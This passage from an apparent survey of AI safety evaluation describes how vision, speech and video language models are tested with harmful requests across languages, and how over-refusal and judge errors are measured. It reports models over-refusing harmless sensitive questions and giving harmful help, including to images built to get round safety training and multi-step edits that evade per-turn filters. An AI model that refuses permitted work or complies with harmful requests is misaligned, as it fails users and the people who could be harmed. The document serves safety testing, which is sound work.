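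These checks make gross mismatches unlikely, but they don't rule out subtler ones. Two requests can share an intent even if one states it plainly and the other only hints at it. Both judges are among the models tested and, as in the translation checks, seeing both versions may have made them lenient. The check on answers probably covers only a sample, since LLaVA-NeXT answered about 933 of the image requests and its reported shares (exactly 25, 68.75 and 6.25 per cent) can't come from 933 answers. A better check would show each person only one version of a request and ask how clearly it seeks something harmful.

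Another useful control is to attach a blank image to the typed request without changing the words, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. The paper also tested two of the models above. A blank image raised LLaVA 1.5's rate of harmful answers by 39 percentage points, but it raised Qwen2.5-VL's only from 4 to 7 per cent, which could be chance. Having any image present may therefore explain much of LLaVA's drop in refusals. For Qwen2.5-VL, the cause is more likely to be what the image contains or how the request is split between text and image. The two studies used different requests and measures, so this comparison is rough.

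Zhang, Li and colleagues also used typed requests to find each open model's refusal direction, a signal like the one that Oppong and colleagues measured for African languages. When they pushed the activations for 50 harmless image requests along this direction, the models refused 68 to 92 per cent of them. With equally large pushes in the opposite direction or an unrelated one, the models refused at most 18 per cent. The mechanism for refusing therefore still works when there is an image, but harmful image requests often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92 per cent of harmful typed requests passed the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 43 per cent of harmful image requests.

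### Combined meanings in eleven languages

*MSTS* consists of 200 photographs, each paired with a short phrase that is dangerous only when combined with the photograph. Röttger and colleagues turned each phrase into a question about whether to do something and a statement of intent to do it, which gave 400 English prompts. Native speakers looked at the photographs while translating the prompts into ten languages, so that they could, for instance, choose pronouns of the right gender.

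People labelled all the answers and split the safe ones into two groups. An answer is "safe by design" if the model recognised the danger, and "safe by accident" if the model misunderstood, asked what the user meant or merely described the picture. Among ten models from 2024, xGen-MM gave unsafe answers to 14 per cent of the English prompts and was safe by accident on 54 per cent, so it recognised the danger in only 32 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers and was safe by accident on 2.5 per cent.

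For the other languages, Röttger and colleagues tested two models on the 200 questions. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in any language. The results for MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small open model, included:

| Language | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Safe by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 12.5% | 85.0% |
| Chinese | 0.5% | 21.5% | 78.0% |
| French | 11.0% | 20.0% | 69.0% |
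| Arabic | 3.0% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| Hindi | 36.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% |

The unsafe rate is the same in Arabic as in English, but the model rarely understood the Arabic prompts, a problem also seen in text tests. Hindi accounts for much of the average gap between English and the ten translations. The translations' unsafe rate averages nearly 8 per cent, but less than 5 per cent without Hindi.

MiniCPM also began its Hindi answers with "yes" unusually often. If it also does this when the photograph shows something harmless, such as an apple, its unsafe answers may come from a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than a failure to refuse. Either fault would endanger users, but the developer would need to fix them differently. Testing the model on a set of harmless Hindi questions would show which fault it has.

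Röttger and colleagues also wrote a text-only version of each English prompt, naming the object in the photograph. Across all 400 prompts, this lowered MiniCPM's unsafe rate from 7.3 to 2.5 per cent and its accidental safety from 9.0 to 2.3 per cent. GPT-4o's unsafe rate stayed at 1.0 per cent, but it misunderstood fewer prompts.

The text-only versions were only in English, however, so these results don't show whether MiniCPM did badly because the prompts were in Hindi or because it struggles to combine Hindi with a picture. Running the 200 questions as typed Hindi would distinguish between these explanations.

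### Spoken requests in five languages

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, recruited 52 researchers to record harmful content in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In some items a person speaks the harmful content and a short typed question follows. In others the whole request is typed, and the recording contains only silence or background noise. Across eight models, the results were:

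| | English | Other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Borderline answers | 10.3% | 13.0% |

These averages appear to pool all the items, only about a quarter of which contain speech. They show that the language gap persists in models that accept sound, but not how much speech adds to it. The gap also varies by model. Voxtral, an open model, gave unsafe answers to as many as 28 per cent of the requests in Spanish and French, about 15 points more than in English.

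Savoldi and colleagues compared input types and found that models generally gave unsafe or borderline answers most often when the harmful content was spoken, at rates of 10 to 44 per cent depending on the model. For most of the open models, even adding audio of silence or noise to a typed request raised the rate, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral.

GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate of the eight models, but 9.9 per cent of its answers were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. It also gave irrelevant answers more often to non-native speakers of English than to native speakers. For five of the models, the difference between native and non-native speakers was negligible or could have been due to chance. Savoldi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that used synthetic voices and found strong effects of accent.

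All five languages are well resourced, so the study provides little evidence about less-resourced languages such as Swahili. The released recordings come from only 26 people, so one unclear speaker or poor microphone could affect a language's results. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether models refuse too much. It also included no requests made entirely in speech.

Tests like this are rare. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 speech models and found that only three came with safety results for any language besides English. Recordings are also harder to collect than written text. Only half of the volunteers agreed to have their recordings made public, and many worried that listeners could recognise their voices saying harmful things.

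Synthetic voices avoid this problem and make it easy to match speech to text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) sends each prompt as both text and synthetic speech. It checks whether the model understood each prompt before scoring the model's safety, which would be sensible in any language.

### Assistants that see and hear

Smart glasses can show an assistant what the wearer is looking at while the wearer talks to it. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 2,902 harmful requests in a synthetic voice, each paired with a 3-to-10-second first-person video. It also recorded whether the danger was to the wearer, somebody in view, somebody elsewhere or nobody in particular.

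With written answers, the unsafe rate was 15.9 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 57.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 86.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Han and colleagues then asked the models separately what the wearer wanted to do, and who could come to harm and how. This let them divide the answers into four groups:

| Model | Understood and refused | Refused without understanding | Understood but not refused | Neither understood nor refused |
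|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |

Gemini's main problem seems to be answering requests that it recognizes as harmful, while VITA-1.5 mostly fails to detect the harm. But, as in *XL-SafetyBench*, a direct question prompts the model to look for harm, so Gemini may not have detected all of these dangers when it first answered.

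Han and colleagues count warnings and safer suggestions as refusals and every other response as unsafe, so a muddled answer could add to the unsafe rate. This matters most for VITA-1.5, which correctly identified what the wearer wanted in only 33.7 per cent of cases.

Models were worst at recognising danger to the wearer. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4 per cent of the requests that endangered a person in view but 46.8 per cent of those that endangered the wearer. Models often classified these requests as entirely harmless, perhaps because they treated risk to the wearer as a personal choice.

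Some of the models can also reply aloud. Han and colleagues transcribed these replies with the speech recogniser Whisper, and GPT-4.1 then scored the transcripts. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers at almost the same rate in speech and in writing (67.8 and 67.4 per cent), but Baichuan-Omni-1.5 did so more often in speech (72.9 per cent, against 66.2 in writing). Transcription could cause part of such a difference, because a recogniser may turn slurred speech into plausible words. GPT-4.1 agreed with human reviewers on 93.8 per cent of the unsafe labels in a sample, but this figure doesn't measure Whisper's accuracy. Having someone listen to some of the recordings would help to check the transcripts.

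A transcript also omits the speaker's age. Han and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same tenth of the items in each of five voices, including children's. Its unsafe rate stayed between 68.3 and 72.1 per cent, with no significant difference between voices. Its responses to children's voices were no safer, even when the speaker was the one in danger.

A silent video alone can make a request unsafe. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) used a test that pairs 2,264 unsafe videos with harmless text. Four open models refused 4.7 to 28.8 per cent of these requests. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some answers not counted as refusals may have contained warnings rather than harmful help.

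### Models that also produce images

A model that edits pictures can produce a harmful image from a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction. It can also produce one through a series of edits that each look harmless. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and images.

They began with 781 harmful pictures a user might want and wrote four kinds of request for each. They did the same with 1,226 harmful texts and three kinds of request, for a total of 6,802 items. Because the desired result stays the same, the tester can see how much the form of the request matters. The unsafe rates of two commercial models were:

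| Task | Output | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a picture from text | image | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit a picture | image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine pictures | image | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit over several turns | image | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text to text | text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Image to text | text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text and image understood together | text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

Lee, Cho and colleagues conclude that models are less safe when they produce images than when they produce text. However, that comparison isn't matched, because the requested images and texts differ and cover different harms. Comparisons within each kind of output are matched, and in these GPT-5 was least safe when it had to combine several images or consider text and an image together.

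*UniSAFE* rates each answer from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 is a harmless output, and 2 and 3 are harmful. On image-to-text requests, the open model Show-o had an unsafe rate of 0.0 per cent and an average rating of 1.00, so it must have given harmless answers to almost all of them rather than refusing. It may not have been able to do what the requests asked.

For commercial models, *UniSAFE* also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the system around it. A product's filter may block a request before it reaches the model, or remove a picture after the model produces it. Testers can often tell the difference because a blocked request returns an error or a standard notice instead of an answer in the model's own words. A single refusal rate doesn't show how much of a product's safety depends on the filter, which may be absent when another company builds on the same model. Filters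 that check one picture or one turn at a time can also miss harm that appears only when several are taken together.

Testers can run an open model on their own machines and compare it with the same model run through a commercial service. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 12B and Amazon's service, and the refusal rates differed by at most three percentage points.

### Refusing harmless images

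Over-refusal with images has been studied less. According to *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the only earlier dataset for it had 300 harmless items. *DUAL-Bench* adds a useful category, "safe completion", for answers that help with the harmless part of a request without increasing any danger.

How much over-refusal a tester finds depends heavily on the requests. D'Incà and colleagues asked five open models to describe ordinary, safe photographs, and the models refused at most 0.5 per cent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead used harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as privacy or self-harm, and added a blank image. The refusal rates without and with the image were:

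| Model | Neutral requests | Sensitive but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

The same white rectangle accompanied every request, so it gave no information about what the user wanted. Telling the models to ignore it removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in the three affected models. A patient who attaches a photograph to a question about an overdose might therefore be refused an answer that she would have received without the photograph. The study used blank images and a line drawing, so real photographs may have a larger or smaller effect.

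Qwen3-VL 8B appears in both studies. It refused 0.1 per cent of the requests to describe safe photographs. It refused 54 per cent of the sensitive requests when they were sent as plain text, and 73 to 86 per cent when they came with a blank image, depending on the image's size. A tester who used only ordinary photographs would conclude that this model has no problem with over-refusal.

The blank image lowered the rate of harmful answers in the three affected commercial models by 5 to 18 points on a matching set of harmful requests. But in Pixtral 12B, an open model, the rate rose from 48 to 81 per cent, so attaching an image doesn't make every model more cautious.

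Measures that make a model safer can also make it refuse safe requests. D'Incà and colleagues took a refusal direction from typed requests, similar to the one Zhang, Li and colleagues found, and strengthened it. Doing this at one layer of Gemma 3 4B made the model refuse 96.4 per cent of safe pictures. The activations for both safe and unsafe pictures already pointed towards refusal, so strengthening that direction affected both.

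To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues measured the average activation for plain coloured images and subtracted it. Their full method raised the refusal rate for unsafe pictures from 0.2–22.9 per cent to 43.3–78.5 per cent. Refusals of safe pictures stayed below 3 per cent in three models but reached 7.3 per cent in Molmo2 and 10.3 per cent in InternVL 3.5. A safety fix therefore needs testing on harmless pictures, even if the original model almost never refused them.

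The counting method can also exaggerate over-refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) identified refusals with a list of phrases that includes "harm reduction" and "self-care", so a helpful answer containing either phrase counts as a refusal. The paper therefore treats its over-refusal rates as upper limits. In a multilingual test, an English list could also undercount refusals, because it would miss most of those in Swahili.

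### Judges that don't see the image or hear the recording

Many judges accept only text, so testers give them a caption or a transcript, which can omit the detail that makes an answer unsafe. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a dishwasher tablet and asks "Should I eat this?", and the model says yes. A judge given only the words would rate the answer harmless, and so might a judge given the caption "a small blue and white block on a plate". If the model says no, the same judge may wrongly record an over-refusal.

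Evidence for this problem comes from a safeguard that D'Incà and colleagues tested, in which a model checks its own answer without the image and rewrites the answer if it seems unsafe. On pictures designed to get around safety training, the safeguard raised the refusal rate by about five percentage points or less in four of five models. In the fifth, Molmo2, the rate rose from 17.2 to 73.2 per cent, so the text of an answer is sometimes enough to reveal the harm.

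For speech, Savoldi and colleagues gave their judge Whisper transcripts because judges that process audio directly are still less reliable. This works when the harm is in the words. But if Whisper gets a key word wrong, the judge may mark a sensible answer as irrelevant, and the transcript doesn't show whether the speaker sounded frightened, sarcastic or very young.

Giving the judge the image doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. Röttger and colleagues used human labels on 4,000 answers, about 4.5 per cent of them unsafe, to test eight automatic judges that accept images. The last column gives the unsafe rate each judge would have reported, estimated from its precision and recall.

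| Judge | Flags that were right | Unsafe answers found | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 68% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 91% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 55% | 20% | 1.7% |

Gemini comes close to the true rate only because its false alarms roughly cancel out the unsafe answers it misses. The errors might not cancel out in another language, which could create a false gap between languages. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the tester still needs human labels for each combination of language and input type. If she has to give the judge captions or transcripts, she can have it rescore some of the labelled answers with the original image or recording and count the verdicts that change.

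## Comparing scores between languages and between models

A model might give no unsafe answers in English and five in Tagalog. Before reporting that it is less safe in Tagalog, a tester should work out how likely a gap this large is to occur by chance, and then check that the two scores measure the same thing.

### Could the gap be chance?

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) sent the same 75 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers. Gaikwad also tried 25 requests for copyrighted text but left them out of the results, because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba song lyrics even if it was willing to copy them.

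The classifier flagged none of the English answers. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could still be as high as 4 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

Because the prompts are parallel, the tester can compare the languages prompt by prompt. A prompt with the same verdict in both languages gives no information about which language is safer, so only the prompts with different verdicts count. If language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail in English or in the other language, like a coin toss. In Tagalog there were five such prompts, and all five failed in Tagalog. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is

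$$p = 2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.063.$$

The calculation multiplies by 2 because five failures in English alone would have been just as surprising. For eight failures, $p$ is 0.008. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8 | 0.008 |
| Bengali | 8 | 0.008 |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.016 |
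| Yoruba | 7 | 0.016 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 0.063 |

The correction for multiple comparisons described earlier divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, giving 0.01, and only Swahili and Bengali pass. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Hindi and Yoruba then pass too, and only Tagalog fails. A tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

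The model passed in Tagalog and failed in Swahili, but this doesn't show that it is less safe in Swahili. Even if all five prompts that failed in Tagalog also failed in Swahili, the two languages would differ on only three prompts, which gives p = 0.25.

Gaikwad instead pools the five languages, which gives 35 unsafe answers out of 375 against 0 out of 75 in English, and reports p = 0.0013. That calculation treats all 450 answers as independent, although they come from only 75 prompts. If one prompt gets unsafe answers in all five languages because of the same ambiguous word, those answers count as five pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. The pooled result also can't show which languages differ from English.

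The test needs both the number of prompts that failed only in English and the number that failed only in the other language. If 12 prompts fail only in Swahili and 4 fail only in English, the net difference is 8, as in Gaikwad's Swahili results, but p is 0.077 instead of 0.008.

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap but doesn't rule out other explanations. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of safe answers in the translated languages and none in English, that alone would produce the pooled gap. Nobody has checked its labels in this experiment. Six of the seven Yoruba failures come from the 25 prompts that include a passage of background text, and no Yoruba speaker has read those answers. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and says it can't distinguish between translation problems, classifier errors and weaknesses in the model.

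### Running each prompt more than once

Gaikwad reports no repeated runs, so some of the failures might disappear on a second attempt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often answers change between runs by sending 876 harmful prompts to four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Over five runs at temperature 0, the least random setting, the label for Llama's answer changed at least once for 5.1 per cent of prompts. At temperature 1, it changed for 23.6 per cent.

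At those rates, about 4 and 18 of 75 prompts would be unstable. The numbers are probably lower for Gaikwad's set, because requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable in Larsen's data. Some of the changes also come from the judge rather than the model. Even so, a gap of five prompts is small enough that a tester should rerun the experiment before relying on it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the tester happened to pick these questions rather than others. Repeating the questions reduces only the first kind. If a test has $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, then

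$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right).$$

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. For the same reason, ten answers to each of 75 prompts are not equivalent to one answer to each of 750 different prompts. The tester should average the ten answers to each prompt first, then compare the averages.

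For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging repeated answers reduces the required gap to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature also makes answers more stable, but Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because that can change the average score. Testers who want to know what answers users get should use the same settings as users. Larsen recommends collecting one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Low-resource languages may need even more, because Zhang and colleagues found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that models' decisions on harmful prompts tend to vary more from run to run in those languages.

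### Whether two rates measure the same thing

More prompts and more runs don't make two rates comparable if the rates measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each test must measure its quantity validly.

The first condition fails if one study sends each prompt once and another sends each prompt five times and counts it as failed if any answer is unsafe. Gaikwad compares the result for Llama with a rate of 79 per cent that other researchers reported for GPT-4 in 2023, and considers the drop consistent with two more years of safety training. But the two figures come from different models, so they are weak evidence of the training's effect.

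The second condition is harder to meet across languages. Translation may remove the harmful request from a prompt, or the judge may misread the answer. Even with good translations, an unsafe rate of 30 per cent in Swahili doesn't show whether the model is weak, whether Swahili is hard for every model, or whether a few prompts are unusually effective in Swahili.

### Item response theory

School exam designers have a similar problem, because a low mark may mean a weak pupil or a hard exam. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the safety version, the test-takers are language models and a "right" answer is a safe one. Ability means how reliably a model gives safe answers, and a difficult prompt is one that often gets unsafe answers.

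The simplest version subtracts the prompt's difficulty $\beta$ from the model's ability $\theta$ and turns the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The probability of a safe answer is 50 per cent if ability equals difficulty, 73 per cent if ability is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if ability is higher by 2.

Zhang and colleagues add terms for language:

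$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

Here $i$ is the prompt, $j$ the model and $L$ the language. The last column gives invented values for one harmful prompt in Swahili.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | the model's safety in English | 1.0 |
| $\beta_i$ | the prompt's difficulty in English | −0.5 |
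| $\alpha_i$ | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 |
| $\gamma_L$ | how much harder the language makes every prompt | 0.2 |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | how much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) | −0.3 |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | how much harder this particular prompt is in this language, beyond the general effect | 0.6 |

The last three terms are zero in English by definition, so the English probability is σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or 95 per cent. In Swahili, the general difficulty of the language lowers it to 93 per cent. The model's weakness in Swahili then lowers it to 88 per cent, and the prompt-specific gap lowers it further to σ(2 × 0.4), or 69 per cent.

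Most of this drop comes from $\tau$, so a native speaker should check the prompt before anyone retrains the model. The developer would have more reason to worry if most of the drop had come from $\delta$.

Estimating these numbers requires many models and many prompts. If many models give far more unsafe answers to a prompt in Swahili than their answers to the other prompts would predict, the estimate of $\tau$ for that prompt goes up.

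### Anchor prompts

The data alone can't separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$. If every prompt is 0.5 harder in Swahili, the cause could be the language in general ($\gamma$ = 0.5) or a separate gap of 0.5 in each prompt ($\tau$), because both give exactly the same predictions.

Researchers use anchor prompts to compare scores between languages and between models. They assume that none of these prompts is unusually hard or easy to answer safely in a particular language, so they attribute any change in how often models answer them safely to the language or the models. Two versions of a school exam can share a few questions for the same purpose.

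Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors from 315 prompts. They removed prompts that almost always or almost never got safe answers, then kept those whose behaviour changed least between English and the other languages, as measured by a standard statistic. The fitting procedure keeps the anchors' $\tau$ close to zero and pulls the other prompts' $\tau$ towards zero unless the data strongly support another value.

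Even with anchors, making Swahili 0.1 harder has the same effect in the formula as making every model 0.1 less safe in Swahili. The split between $\gamma$ and the average $\delta$ therefore depends on assumptions built into the fitting, so interpreting only their combined effect is safer.

### English as the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues used the MultiJail prompts in English and nine other languages, ranging from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 scored.

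The unsafe rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. If language made no difference, English would have the highest rate in about one configuration in ten, or about six of the 61.

The pattern was strongest in Grok. Its configurations without extended reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4 per cent of the English prompts and 18.8 per cent of the Bengali ones. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0 and 6.8 per cent. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research.

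The count of 22 overstates the independent evidence, because settings of the same model tend to give similar results. With one setting per model, English was worst for six of the 16 models. That proportion is similar, but the sample is small and several of the models are closely related.

A second test with XSafety prompts also found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but they weren't all the same ones. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed the pattern, and eight GPT configurations newly showed it. This supports the general finding that English isn't always the safest language, but it is weaker evidence that any particular model family is least safe in English.

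The models may have given fewer unsafe answers in other languages because they understood fewer of the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to check Grok's answers for signs of poor comprehension. It found them in 2.2 per cent of the answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Excluding these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English was still at least 6 points higher than in each of the three languages.

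The check is reassuring, but under its instructions any refusal counted as a sign of understanding. A model that recognised one alarming word in a Javanese prompt and refused without understanding the rest would be counted as having understood the prompt.

### Bad translations and harmless prompts

In the same study, native speakers rated the translations of 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave 40 of them a 1 or 2, meaning poor or unintelligible, and found noticeable problems in 66 more. Together, these make up 11 per cent of the prompts, which were supposed to have native-quality translations.

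Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the overall variation in the prompt-specific gaps, but a few bad translations can still distort the results for individual prompts. Six of the 50 most extreme gaps in the rated languages involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, and the word for illegal drugs became the word for medicine.

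The car prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. It also affects the paper's conclusion that the largest gaps cluster in weapons and in physical crimes such as theft. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.0, the highest of any category. Without the seven from the car prompt, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for bullying. The average for weapons (2.7) does not depend on the car prompt.

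Some extreme gaps remained even where the translation was perfect. Native speakers looked at 30 such prompts and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. Culture is therefore a plausible cause of some gaps, but 30 prompts are too few to show how often it is the cause.

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 supposedly harmful English originals, or 14 per cent, as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer it is being unhelpful, but the refusal counts as safe, so MultiJail's safety score partly rewards over-refusal. People might rate the prompts differently from GPT-5.2. Its ratings did not correlate significantly with the prompt-specific gaps, so ambiguous prompts don't seem to cause the differences between languages.

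### Checks on the judge

Two of the paper's authors compared GPT-5.2's labels with their own on 300 answers, 30 in each language. Their safe or unsafe labels matched GPT-5.2's 93 per cent of the time for one and 97 per cent for the other. They used Google Translate and had help from native speakers only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Thirty answers per language are far too few to estimate GPT-5.2's error rates well enough to correct the unsafe rates.

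When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge and the sample was enlarged, the unsafe rate rose from 28.8 to 32.7 per cent for one Grok configuration and from 6.6 to 9.7 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The ranking stayed the same, but GPT-4o mini's rate rose by nearly half. Three judges disagreed about 16 per cent of the Javanese answers and 9.5 per cent of the English ones, so small gaps between these languages could depend on the choice of judge.

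### How far to trust the estimates

The MultiJail prompts were originally written in English. Wording that works well in English may lose force in translation, as results for plain requests in *ROK-FORTRESS* suggested for Korean, and this could make English look less safe than it is. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result, because translation should affect all models alike, while the pattern differs between model families. That argument isn't conclusive, since some models may be more sensitive than others to exact wording. Comparable prompts written natively in each language would be a better test.

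The method of choosing anchors is a heuristic that can fail. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew which anchors were correct. When a quarter of the prompts were harder outside English, 8 per cent of the chosen anchors were wrong. When half were harder, 60 per cent were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. The method did much better when some prompts were harder outside English and others easier, as in the estimates from real data. However, those estimates depend on the anchors.

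The formula also assumes that each prompt separates safer models from less safe ones equally sharply in every language, because $\alpha_i$ has no subscript for language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard give reasons to doubt this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026). They fitted similar statistical models to the answers of about 100 small open language models on translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On the mathematics test, agreement between languages about which questions were difficult was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, but agreement about which ones separated the language models sharply was only 0.19.

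Dhar and colleagues used anchors to adjust for each language's overall difficulty and found that 48 per cent of the mathematics questions and 32 per cent of the general knowledge questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. These tests did not measure safety, but they show that translated questions often aren't equivalent to the originals.

With one of the other languages as the reference instead of English, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of reference language. That choice does affect which prompts are listed as problems. Two reference languages typically shared only about 55 of their 100 largest gaps. A developer could use such a list to decide which prompts to check first, but it isn't a definitive record of weaknesses.

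Holding back data is another way to test the estimates. When Zhang and colleagues left out a whole language, the fitted formula gave a safe answer a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one in 87.5 per cent of random pairs, compared with 70.1 per cent when they used each configuration's average rate. When they left out a whole family of models, a table of average rates for each prompt and language did better than the formula (86.3 against 83.4 per cent). The formula may therefore be more useful for predicting results for a new language than for a new family of models.

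The models were all commercial services, mostly small, fast or older ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for current flagship models or for open models.

### Ranking models

Every configuration answered the same prompts, so within a single language the ranking by unsafe rate was very close to the ranking from item response theory. Across all languages, however, 43 per cent of configurations moved by ten places or more between the two rankings, partly because $\theta$ is defined as safety in English, while the average unsafe rate covers ten languages. A developer choosing a model for Thailand needs $\theta + \delta$ for Thai, or the Thai unsafe rate, rather than either overall ranking.

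The number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten models form 45 pairs, which makes 450 comparisons across ten languages. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that claims that one model was better than another held up only after pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. Rankings can also depend on the choice of prompts, as in Migone's 79-language study.

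A tester who wants to show that model A loses more safety than model B between English and Swahili has to compare the two losses directly. Finding that A's loss is statistically significant and B's isn't doesn't show that the losses differ, for the same reason that Gaikwad's results don't show a difference between Swahili and Tagalog. For each prompt, the tester can calculate how much more often each model fails in Swahili than in English, subtract B's figure from A's, and then test whether the average across prompts differs from zero.

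### What to report

To let readers check a comparison, a report should give:

- the number of prompts, who wrote and translated them, and any that the tester removed from one language or all of them;
- the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, the number of answers to each prompt, and whether one unsafe answer was enough to count as a failure;
- the unsafe, refusal and invalid rates in each language, with a margin of error for each;
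- for each pair of languages or models, how many prompts failed only in the first and how many only in the second;
- how many comparisons the tester made and how she corrected for them;
- the judge, its instructions, and its agreement with people in each language, with the number of answers they checked.

The fourth item takes up little space and lets anyone repeat the paired test. Publishing the label for each answer would be even better. For the last item, the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes naming the languages in which researchers did not validate the judge. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) recommends testing whether the judge's verdict changes when the same answer appears in another language.

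### The trouble with one average

Suppose model A has an unsafe rate of 2 per cent in nine languages and 40 per cent in the tenth, while model B has a rate of 6 per cent in all ten. A's average is 5.8 per cent and B's is 6.0, so a ranking by average puts A first, even though A is much less safe than B in the tenth language. Weighting the average by number of users may hide the problem further if few people speak that language.

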